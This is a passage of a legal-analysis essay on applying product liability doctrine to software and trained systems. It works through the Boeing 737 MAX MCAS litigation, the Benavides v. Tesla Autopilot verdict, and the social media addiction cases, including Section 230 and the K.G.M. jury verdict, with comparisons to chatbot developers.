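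The "major" rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault, and deal with it within four seconds. To test this, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly in the simulator instead of giving MCAS a false reading. The NTSB notes that a false reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots in Boeing's tests therefore had far fewer distractions than the crews of the aircraft that crashed.

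Even in those easier conditions, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 mention the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. If the ten-second movement on the Lion Air flight covered the full 2.5 degrees at a steady rate, a pilot who reacted after four seconds would have stopped it at one degree rather than 2.5.

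### Was it a design defect?

A court would first have to decide what Boeing's "intended design" was. MCAS followed its detailed requirements, such as those for its trigger and its limit on movement. But Boeing's requirement sheets also stated that MCAS should have no "objectionable interaction" with piloting the aircraft and should not interfere with recovery from a dive, and it violated both requirements in the two crashes. A claimant could argue that the software departed from its intended design and so had a manufacturing defect. This argument is as weak as it is for a chatbot's behaviour rules, because the broad requirements described the result Boeing hoped for, while the detailed ones determined what every MAX would do.

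Another piece of MAX software fits the manufacturing category better than MCAS, whose danger came from the plan itself. Boeing intended every MAX to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. The supplier's software linked the alert to an optional display, so the alert was inoperative on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. It departed from Boeing's plan, as a loose brake pin departs from Honda's, but the fault affected every aircraft without the display, as a design defect would. A software bug can therefore have features of both types of defect.

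Under the risk-utility test, the obvious alternative design is to compare the two sensors' readings before moving the tail. Boeing adopted a two-sensor design after the crashes, and the FAA recertified the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, as American Machinist reports. Federal courts generally do not let claimants use a change the maker made after an accident to prove a defect, but they may allow such evidence if the maker disputes that the change was feasible. Evidence about the tanker avoids this difficulty because Boeing built the tanker's two-sensor version before the MAX.

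The cost of the alternative, C in the formula, would have been mostly programming, testing and certification, since both sensors were already on the aircraft. Two sensors that disagree do not show which one is right, so the safest response is probably to turn MCAS off. Losing MCAS in those cases is U in the formula. That loss looks small, because Boeing's chief technical pilot had told the FAA that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight.

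The loss, L, is very large. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Micheál Ryan, a passenger on the Ethiopian flight (Corry, 2026, *Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker*). At that rate, damages for the deaths of all 157 people on board would total about $4.6 billion. A change that prevented one such crash in a fleet of a thousand aircraft would then be worth up to $4.6 million per aircraft. Other juries might award much less, but even a tenth of that would pay for a lot of programming.

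Boeing's best defence would have been that trained pilots could handle the failure. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same false reading, used the cutout switches and landed safely. But a design also has to be reasonably safe for slower or more confused crews if the maker can foresee them, and Boeing's 2012 simulator test makes it very hard to argue that a slow response was unforeseeable. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently, and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

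Boeing could also have relied on the FAA's approval. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of FAA rules. Compliance with safety rules is usually evidence in the maker's favour, but it does not normally decide a design claim.

The consumer-expectations test is simpler. Passengers do not need to know what a stabiliser is to expect that an airliner will not keep pushing its nose down, against the pilots' efforts, because one sensor is wrong. Experts would still have to prove that this happened, but the flight recorders provided most of that evidence. A judge who followed *Soule* might refuse to let the jury apply the test, on the ground that ordinary people do not know how a stability system should handle bad data or how fast a crew should react. Jurors could hardly judge the pilots' conduct without experts, but the passengers'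 side still has the better argument, because the dive is the sort of simple failure that Baxter left to this test.

Families could also have claimed that Boeing failed to warn pilots about MCAS. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. In March 2016, on the same day it approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. Most MAX pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash.

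### What the courts decided

No court ruled on these arguments in the Ethiopian Airlines cases, because Boeing accepted liability in November 2021. AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes* quotes Boeing's admission that it produced an aircraft with an "unsafe condition" that was a proximate cause of the families' losses. Boeing also agreed not to blame the pilots, the sensor's maker or the company that wrote the software to Boeing's specification. All but two of the families who sued accepted the terms, according to FlightGlobal.

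The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021) made Boeing liable for all compensatory damages that the families could prove. It limited any trial to the amount of those damages and ended the exchange of evidence about fault. Boeing's admission of liability applied only to these lawsuits. In return, the families gave up punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2021). This concession was probably valuable to Boeing, since the 2012 simulator result could have affected a jury as the fuel tank evidence did in the Pinto case.

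Most families settled, and the first trial over damages began in late 2025. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that the Ryan family's case was the third to go before a federal jury in Illinois. In May 2026 another jury had awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American, as Corry reports. The jurors in these trials decided how much compensation the families should receive and did not have to consider whether MCAS was defective. The accident reports do not resolve that question either. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the Lion Air crash, states that it is not intended to assign blame or liability.

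### A record of each choice

A trial about the design would have had unusually good evidence. The House Committee found an email of 17 December 2015 in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It also found that two managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved the stronger version of MCAS on 30 March 2016. When an engineer asked that June what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A week later, participants in a meeting discussed false high readings and recorded that no redesign was needed. A lawyer could have shown each document to the person who wrote it and asked for the reasons.

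The effect of each choice is also easy to follow. Anyone who knows the trigger, the five-second pause and the 2.5-degree limit can work out how MCAS will respond to a false reading, and how it would have responded if one of them had been different. OpenAI also had records of its choices, but it had to audit its training data to connect a reward for playfulness with the goblins. A claimant against an AI developer may therefore need experiments to show that a training decision caused the harm, even after obtaining every document about that decision.

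Despite Boeing's records, the people in charge did not necessarily understand the system. Teal, the chief project engineer, told committee staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. In a negligence case, lawyers might have spent years arguing over who should have known these things. Strict liability would have made that argument unnecessary.

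## Benavides v. Tesla: driver assistance used where it was not meant to work

Boeing accepted liability before a jury could judge its flight software, but Tesla fought a similar claim to a verdict. The claim arose from a fatal crash in Florida involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Engineers had set some of Autopilot's behaviour through explicit rules, such as when a driver could switch it on. Its ability to recognise objects in camera images came from training on pictures that people had labelled. Autopilot is therefore somewhat more like a chatbot than the 737 MAX's flight software is, although the arguments at trial were mostly about the explicit rules.

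### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S to help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, which he made two or three times a week. On the night of 25 April 2019 he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with curves, no central divider and very little lighting. Pedestrians often used the road and cars often stopped beside it. McGee had Autopilot on. It combined cruise control, which kept a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The software capped the speed at 45 miles per hour on roads like this one, but McGee overrode the cap by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 while Autosteer stayed on.

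He then dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it. Card Sound Road ended ahead at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it had not braked or sounded an alarm for any of them.

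Autopilot monitored whether a driver was paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. After three warnings, it locked the driver out for the rest of the drive, a lockout Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often cleared them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning from another. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out this history, most of which Tesla did not dispute.

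Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They sued McGee separately and settled with him (Fortune, 2025). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the suit against Tesla as the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to Autopilot's terms or ignored its warnings, so Tesla could blame only McGee.

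### The claims that reached the jury

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims had enough evidence to go to trial. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim. Florida limits such claims to errors in making the particular product, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that the Autopilot in McGee's car differed from the one Tesla intended. They asked her to hold off, arguing that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects and that experts had not yet worked out how to classify them. Bloom called this argument "specious" and said that new and complex technology did not relieve them of the need for proof.

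Some legal scholars also think that trained behaviour can be a manufacturing defect, and Bloom's ruling leaves that possible in other cases. The plaintiffs had not identified any Tesla specification that McGee's car failed to meet, so Bloom had nothing to compare the car with.

The design claim survived because Bloom held that the plaintiffs' two experts had given a jury enough to find that Autopilot was defective and that the defects were a substantial cause of the crash. She set out both of the tests that Florida has used since *Aubin*, consumer expectations and risk-utility, but did not analyse them separately. The experts, forensic engineer and accident reconstructionist Alan Moore and autonomous-systems safety specialist Mary Cummings, criticised which roads Autopilot would work on, how it monitored the driver, and its failure to warn or brake for what it had detected.

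A failure-to-warn claim also went to trial. McGee had never opened the owner's manual, which normally defeats such a claim in Florida. Judge Bloom let the claim proceed because the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and a jury might decide that Tesla had made its warnings too hard to find.

### Limits on where Autopilot would work

An operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and other limited-access roads, and required "a fully attentive driver". Card Sound Road had cross traffic, pedestrians and no central divider, but the software let McGee turn Autopilot on there. Moore and Cummings considered this a design defect.

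Their alternative was geofencing, which uses a car's location to block a feature outside approved areas. Tesla already had most of the technology this required. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and the software already used that information to limit speed. The car could also display Autosteer as "unavailable", and Tesla blocked the feature when a seatbelt was unfastened or the headlights were off. A Tesla expert admitted that in 2019 the company could have confined Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. General Motors did so with its Super Cruise system. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash.

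Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT-6, used geofencing. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so General Motors had to be more careful about where the system worked. Autopilot required hands on the wheel, and guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers left drivers of such systems to decide when to use them. Under Florida law, following industry standards is evidence in Tesla's favour but is not decisive.

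In the risk-utility formula, C, the extra cost of a geofence, would have been low, so the argument is mainly about U, the value lost by adding one. Tesla said that drivers would lose a feature that made them safer, and that a geofence would slow future improvements by limiting data collection to a few approved roads. The second loss hardly arises for a loader or a fuel tank, but it is real for a system that learns from use. It is also awkward for Tesla to raise before a jury, because the plaintiffs had argued before the trial that Tesla put off fixing Autopilot because it wanted the data, and offered this as a reason to punish it.

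The jury had good reason to think Tesla should have used a geofence. Geofencing was cheap, was already on sale in another car, and matched the limits in Tesla's own manual. Tesla's best point was that nobody could show how much safer a geofence would have made its cars overall. The plaintiffs' evidence concerned one driver and a few official investigations.

### Monitoring the driver

The experts proposed two changes to how Autopilot kept drivers attentive. One, from Moore, was for a strikeout to disable Autopilot for a week. Tesla objected that McGee's strikeouts would then have come at different times, so nobody could know whether he would have been suspended on the day of the crash. Bloom found this persuasive but thought the jury should decide. Faced with week-long suspensions, McGee would either have behaved better to keep a feature he used for at least 84 per cent of his driving time,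 or have kept misusing it and probably lost it. His 23 strikeouts would have meant 23 weeks of suspension, which is longer than he had owned the car.

Moore had little evidence for the idea. He had talked to other Tesla owners who faced a similar lockout and called this an "empirical study", but Tesla pointed out that he had recorded no names or dates. The seven-day suspension that Tesla later introduced was stronger support. Bloom wrote that the company could hardly have introduced it without considering the safety benefit.

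Cummings would have replaced the wheel sensor with a camera that watched the driver's face. Tesla answered that only four cars used such cameras in 2019 and that its sensor had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash. The second point supports Cummings's argument, because McGee was holding the wheel while he looked at the floor. After the 2016 crash, the NTSB had already called force on the wheel a "poor surrogate" for attention. A camera would probably have cost more than a longer suspension, which needed only a software change, but it would have checked whether the driver was watching the road.

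### Braking for a parked car

The remaining theory was that the car should have braked or warned McGee because it had detected the stop sign and the Tahoe. Cummings noted that the car detected the stop sign about 61 metres ahead, a little over two seconds away at 62 miles per hour. The Model 3 that Consumer Reports retested in 2018 stopped from 60 miles per hour in about 41 metres, so McGee's car probably had room for an emergency stop if it had braked at once.

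Tesla had designed its emergency braking to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and it argued that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided this crash. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo models from that year. Bloom excluded his daytime tests at 25 miles per hour because they were too unlike the crash, but she allowed the night tests, in which cars approached the side of a Tahoe at about 61 miles per hour. Tesla also argued that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily and might then be hit from behind. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' experts did not dispute this.

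The theory looks weak on this evidence under the risk-utility test, because nobody identified a better system available in 2019. It had a better chance under the consumer-expectations test. Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not need to show an alternative design if a reasonable consumer in McGee's position would have expected the car to warn him or brake in time. She let Cummings testify about those expectations, which Baxter would not have allowed under California's everyday test.

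Tesla had done much to raise expectations. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2016 that the car's radar would let it brake for any dense object in its path, even "an alien spaceship". In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. However, according to the manual, the cruise control "is not a collision warning or avoidance system", and Tesla pointed out that Musk had also cautioned that Autopilot did not account for stop signs. Tesla added that nobody could reasonably expect a car to do what no other car could do, or to stop while the driver was pressing the accelerator. The argument about the accelerator is hard to rebut, even given Musk's statements.

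### Whether McGee was the only cause

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his eyes on the floor, and he knew the junction because he had stopped there dozens of times. He admitted that it was his job to watch the road and that he would not have crashed if he had been watching it. Moore conceded that people ran that stop sign without Autopilot and that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. Tesla argued that any safety feature, even a seatbelt, may encourage a few reckless drivers, and that punishing manufacturers for this would discourage them from making cars safer.

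The plaintiffs had answered most of this before the trial. They said that an injury can have several legal causes and that a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The plaintiffs argued that the design partly caused his inattention, because people stop watching when a system steers well for many miles. Bloom agreed that a jury could reach that conclusion. The plaintiffs had to show that a better design would more likely than not have prevented the crash, but they did not have to rule out every other possibility.

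Tesla would have had difficulty calling this misuse unforeseeable. It had recorded each of McGee's strikeouts, and federal investigators had warned it about inattentive drivers years earlier. The 45-mile-per-hour rule also shows that Tesla expected people to use Autopilot away from highways, despite what the manual said. Florida's consumer-expectations test, like California's in *Barker*, covers any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

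### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla's share of the compensation came to more than $42 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Punitive damages against a carmaker in Florida require a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Earlier that year, a Florida appeal court had refused to let the plaintiff in another Autopilot case, *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, seek them, reasoning that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because the plaintiffs before her had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. Tesla argued that the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same. It also argued that Florida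 caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant must pay, which would reduce the $200 million to about $127 million.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida (case no. 26-10858). By July 2026, outside groups were filing briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla after finding the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, joined by groups representing insurers and technology companies, also asks for a reversal. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask for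 the same but would accept the three-to-one cap as a fallback, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

The appeal could undo the whole verdict even if most of the case against Tesla was sound. Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if the evidence for any one of the plaintiffs' theories was insufficient, because the verdict does not show which theory the jury accepted. The braking theory was weak, so the plaintiffs might have had a safer verdict if they had left it out.

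### The trained part of Autopilot

According to Tesla, the design case that went to the jury consisted of the same three theories. Each concerned an explicit choice by Tesla's engineers: which roads Autopilot would start on, what it would accept as evidence that the driver was paying attention, and when the car would brake. The jurors could find for the plaintiffs on any of these theories without deciding whether Tesla had trained its vision system well.

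Cummings did criticise Autopilot's training data. She cited a statement, which Bloom's order attributes to the owner's manual, that only barriers on or near highways would be labelled for the vision system to recognise. She argued that without labelled examples from other roads, Autopilot was in effect blind there. She used this as a reason to keep Autopilot off those roads, although the obvious remedy for the gap in training data would have been to label more obstacles from rural roads. Her argument was much easier to prove, because a geofence would have made Autopilot unavailable that night however well the system had been trained. To prove that better labels would have helped, the plaintiffs would probably have had to retrain the system and show that the new version behaved differently.

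The evidence does not establish that the trained perception failed. The car detected the Tahoe, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was blind. Tesla said the detection came from a "shadow mode", in which the software recorded its detections to help develop future features but could not steer or brake. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own, and the plaintiffs blamed the "complex algorithms" that ran the car. This uncertainty would have been a serious problem for the plaintiffs if their whole case had depended on how the software worked internally.

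The question of perception would be harder to avoid in a highway crash, because Tesla meant Autopilot to work on highways. In February 2023, Genesis Mendoza's Model S was traveling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on when it hit a fire engine parked across a lane of Interstate 680 in California. The crash killed Mendoza and badly injured his brother. The family accused Tesla of selling a defective product and misleading buyers about what it could do. Tesla settled on confidential terms before the case reached a jury, as 凤凰网 reported in September 2026. Three months earlier, it had settled a case over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system.

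## Social media cases: systems trained to hold attention

Training was a side issue in *Benavides* but is more central to the lawsuits over Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Thousands of young people and their families say these apps are addictive because the companies built them to keep children watching for as long as possible. If they are right, the systems did what the companies trained them to do, and the training objective itself was dangerous. Trial judges in California have disagreed about whether product liability law covers such a claim, and the first jury to decide one of these cases applied negligence law instead.

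### How a recommender learns to hold attention

A recommender is the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees next. Typically, the company records how people responded to earlier posts, including how long they watched and whether they pressed "like". It trains a model on those records to predict how a particular user will respond to a new post. The system then scores each candidate, and a simple version of the score might be

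**score = (w₁ × chance of a like) + (w₂ × chance of a share) + (w₃ × expected viewing time)**

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, and the user's reactions become data for the next round of training. Engineers decide which reactions to count and set the weights, w₁ to w₃, but they don't choose the posts. The weights serve much the same purpose as the reward signals OpenAI uses to train a chatbot.

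An objective like this can have effects that nobody at the company chose. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) summarises the plaintiffs' complaint in the federal cases, which describes a depressed child who spends time on a video about suicide and then receives more and more of them. This can happen without any engineer writing a rule about suicide, because longer viewing is enough to raise the scores of similar videos. Unlike OpenAI, which could say that it had never wanted goblins, a company that trains for viewing time can hardly say that long viewing surprised it.

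Engineers designed many of the other features directly. According to the complaint, these include endless feeds, late-night notifications, and a deletion process for Facebook and Instagram accounts that involves about seven buttons. Some alleged features combine a deliberate choice with a trained prediction. For example, the plaintiffs say TikTok may hold back a video it predicts a user will like until just before that user would otherwise close the app. Unpredictable rewards like this also keep people playing slot machines. The companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they profit when users stay longer.

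### Kuhl's objections to strict liability

The California state cases went to one judge, Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court. The companies filed a demurrer, arguing that the claims failed in law even if the alleged facts were true. Kuhl's decision in *Social Media Cases* (2023) covered a master complaint and the claims of three young users. She dismissed all four product liability claims but allowed an ordinary negligence claim to continue.

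Kuhl first objected that the platforms were not products. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if people buy and use them in a similar enough way, but services do not. Kuhl explained that courts had created strict liability to help buyers of mass-produced goods, who often had no dealings with the manufacturer and would have struggled to prove that it was careless. A social media company deals with its users directly. The plaintiffs replied that everybody gets the same software. Kuhl accepted this but thought the algorithms then tailored each person's experience as a service would. She gave no weight to the companies' habit of calling their platforms "products" in business settings.

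California courts had already allowed product claims over some things that resemble software. In 1985 an appeal court applied strict liability to a printed flight chart that left out the highest land near an airport. In 2014 another court declined to rule out a product claim over pharmacy software that had cut a serious warning from a patient's drug information. Kuhl distinguished these cases because the chart had the same defect for every pilot, and the pharmacy software was simple and treated all users alike. On this reasoning a chatbot would probably fall outside product law too, since its answers depend on the conversation. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service.

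Kuhl also thought that neither design test would work, because both depend on a product being "a static thing" with a known purpose. People expect a lawn mower to cut grass without cutting their feet, but different people use social media for very different reasons. Her examples were a grandmother who wants pictures of her grandchildren, a business looking for customers and a child who likes videos of puppies. The plaintiffs had listed 22 alternative designs, including age checks, limits on session length and a feed with an end, but had not defined the platforms' proper purpose. She did not see how jurors could identify an ordinary consumer's expectations, or weigh a design's benefits, without knowing that purpose.

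Last, she objected that both tests examine the product and ignore its maker's intent. The plaintiffs accused the companies of deliberately manipulating children for money, so the harmful parts of the apps were "features" and not "bugs". She said applying product law to this conduct was like forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole".

### Varied users and the two tests

*The platform is the product*, an essay on SCOCAblog, a site about the California Supreme Court, argues that Kuhl confused the product with its output. It compares the platform to a hammer, which is a product whether its owner builds a house with it or hangs a picture. The comparison is imperfect because a hammer does not change in response to its user. The essay's stronger point is that the same design produces everyone's feed, even though the feeds differ. In the terms used for chatbots, users share a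 blueprint, and a court could examine the objective and its weights without looking at every feed.

Kuhl's examples also concern what people want from an app, whereas the consumer-expectations test concerns how safe they expect it to be. The grandmother and the child want different things from Facebook, but both could expect that ordinary use will not make a child ill. Under *Soule*, the judge would still have to decide whether jurors can tell from everyday experience when a feed falls below a minimum standard of safety. Many jurors have used these apps, which helps the plaintiffs, but proving that an app had caused a particular illness would require experts.

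Kuhl's argument is stronger against the risk-benefit test. Ray Barker's loader had a distinct benefit and risk: it lifted lumber, and it could tip over. With a recommender, the same hour of viewing may be entertainment for one user and compulsion for another. This makes it hard to put a value on U, what users lose when a company trains its recommender to hold their attention less well.

That difficulty is smaller for specific changes. Stopping notifications to children at night, for example, would take very little away from anyone. The companies can show two versions of a feed to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results, so they could measure some effects of a change more easily than Ford or a chatbot developer could. Under *Barker*, the companies would have had the burden of justifying the design, presumably with such evidence. The plaintiffs lost that advantage when Kuhl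 dismissed the product claims, and her point about varied users does not seem a good enough reason for that.

### One feature at a time

Hundreds of similar cases went to a federal judge in northern California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In November 2023, a month after Kuhl's decision, she rejected both sides' "all or nothing" approach and examined each alleged defect separately. Kuhl had ruled on California law, but the product claims before Gonzalez Rogers arose under New York and Georgia law. As SCOCAblog reports, she declined to call whole platforms products but held that specific "functionalities" were similar enough to tangible property to count as products. She granted the companies' motions in part, so only some of the product claims survived.

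This approach suits a feature such as an age check. The plaintiffs say that Facebook stopped children who entered a birth date that put them under 13, then immediately let them try again with an earlier date. The check works the same way for everyone, and a better one is easy to describe. A court could compare the age check to a safety lock on a household product.

A recommender is harder to separate from the rest of an app. An endless feed of dull posts would hold few people for long, and a very accurate recommender might do less harm if the feed stopped after twenty posts. If the danger comes from the combination, a court that considers each feature separately could find each one tolerable and miss the danger. The plaintiffs would do better to describe the combination as the defect, much as a claimant against Boeing could have objected to the single sensor together with the repeated movements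 of the tail.

A third judge, in California, left open whether Snapchat is a product. In *Neville v. Snap*, families sued over the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl from other Snapchat users. Snap argued in its demurrer that Snapchat was a service. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue, because the Restatement's definition of a product long predates such technology. A SCOCAblog essay welcomes the decision and reports that another California court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", and that courts have split over the Uber app.

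All three are trial judges, so none of their rulings binds the other two. Kuhl's view seems the least convincing of the three as a general rule for software because it could exclude any program that adapts to its user. Gonzalez Rogers's approach at least lets a court apply the design tests to the parts of an app they fit.

### Section 230 and the line between design and content

Even a good design claim can fail under Section 230 if it is really a complaint about what other people posted. Congress passed this federal statute in 1996, partly in response to a New York decision that held an online service liable as a publisher because it removed some offensive messages and left others. That decision made it safer for a service to remove nothing. Under the statute, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from someone else. A person defamed by a post can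 therefore sue its author, but usually not the site.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the most useful precedent for the plaintiffs. Snapchat's "Speed Filter" displayed how fast a user was moving, and many users suspected that the app would reward them for recording 100 miles per hour or more. In May 2017 two boys died when their car left the road at over 100 miles per hour, and one of them had used the filter shortly before. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let their parents' claim of negligent design proceed. It reasoned that Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe app without altering anything that users posted. *Lemmon* does not settle whether Snapchat is a product, because nobody had asked the court to decide that.

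The companies preferred the same court's 2019 decision in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*. A man died after buying heroin from someone he met on a website. The site's algorithm had recommended a discussion group to him and notified him of new messages there. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site because it was acting as a publisher of other people's messages. Choosing which posts to show on social media is ordinary publishing, as in *Dyroff*, but training a recommender to keep a child online looks much more like designing the Speed Filter.

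Kuhl followed *Lemmon*. The plaintiffs alleged that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and rewards harmed children regardless of which posts they saw, and the companies could change all of these features without removing any posts. She compared the features to the paper that Shakespeare's sonnets are printed on, rather than to the poems. She rejected the companies' free-speech defence for similar reasons. A demurrer in California fails if any part of the claim is sound, so she did not have to decide which features were design and which were publishing.

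The companies replied that the injuries would be "inexplicable" without the posts. This argument has some force, since people scroll to see posts. However, *Lemmon* established that a company is not immune merely because the harm would not have happened without other people's content. Proof is the greater difficulty. Some plaintiffs developed eating disorders after seeing posts that glorified thinness, and an expert would have to separate the effect of those posts, for which the companies are not liable, from the effect of the hours that the design kept the child online.

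In Los Angeles Superior Court, Kuhl noted that the claims about engagement "do not challenge algorithms that decide what content to publish". Choosing posts is the main thing a recommender learns to do, and it may be what holds people's attention best, but it is also what Section 230 most plausibly protects. The plaintiffs' claims were safer when they targeted features that engineers had designed directly, as in *Benavides*. A chatbot developer would find it harder to use Section 230 as a defense because its own model writes the answers.

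### Negligence instead of strict liability

Kuhl based the negligence claim on a general rule in California's Civil Code that everyone must take ordinary care in managing their property. Courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons. In 2023 a California appeal court had applied the rule to a company that rented out electric scooters through an app, after a pedestrian tripped over a badly parked scooter the company had failed to move. Kuhl saw no reason to exempt social media companies. On the facts alleged, they had intended heavy use by children and knew from research that such use could harm them.

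Negligence is in some ways worse for the plaintiffs than strict liability, because a record of careful testing is a better defence against it. But it also makes what the company knew central to the trial. The plaintiffs alleged that Snap's own research in 2018 found that over a third of users thought it extremely or very important to keep up a "Streak", a run of days on which two friends message each other. Under either theory, that finding would be evidence of how the feature affects people, but in a negligence case it could also prove that Snap knew about the pressure and kept the feature anyway.

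Jurors may find such evidence easier to judge than engineering, because the argument that a company should have taken more care with children does not depend on retraining a recommender. The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) makes this point about the first case to reach a jury, saying it did not require a doctorate in engineering or dozens of technical experts.

### What the K.G.M. jury decided

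The plaintiff in that case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and had been online "all day long" as a child. She testified that she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants. The strict liability claims never reached the jury because Kuhl had ruled that the platforms were not products.

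The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contained seven questions. The first two were whether Meta had been "negligent in the design or operation of Instagram" and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The others concerned warnings:

- whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors;
- whether it knew, or should have known, that users would not realise this;
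- whether it failed to warn them adequately;
- whether a reasonable platform designer or operator would have given a warning;
- whether the lack of one was a substantial factor in the harm.

Jurors answered yes to all seven questions and gave the same answers on the matching *Verdict Form* for YouTube. They did not have to compare Instagram with an alternative design or say what an ordinary consumer would expect.

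*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that ten of the twelve jurors consistently sided with K.G.M. California requires only nine to agree. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, after finding that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Meta's share of the $6 million total is $4.2 million and Google's is $1.8 million.

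Causation was probably the weakest part of her case. Meta blamed a turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's records showed that she had watched its short vertical videos, which have the endless scroll she complained about, for about one minute a day on average. However, she did not have to prove the apps were the only cause, and her lawyers had also criticised autoplay and notifications.

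The verdict reveals little about recommenders. The first question covered the whole "design or operation" of each app, so jurors could agree on negligence without agreeing on which feature was at fault. They also had instructions to ignore the content of the posts and videos, which left them little basis for judging how well the recommender had chosen. As with Tesla, a jury held the maker of a partly trained system liable, but its answers don't show whether the training mattered.

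### After the verdict

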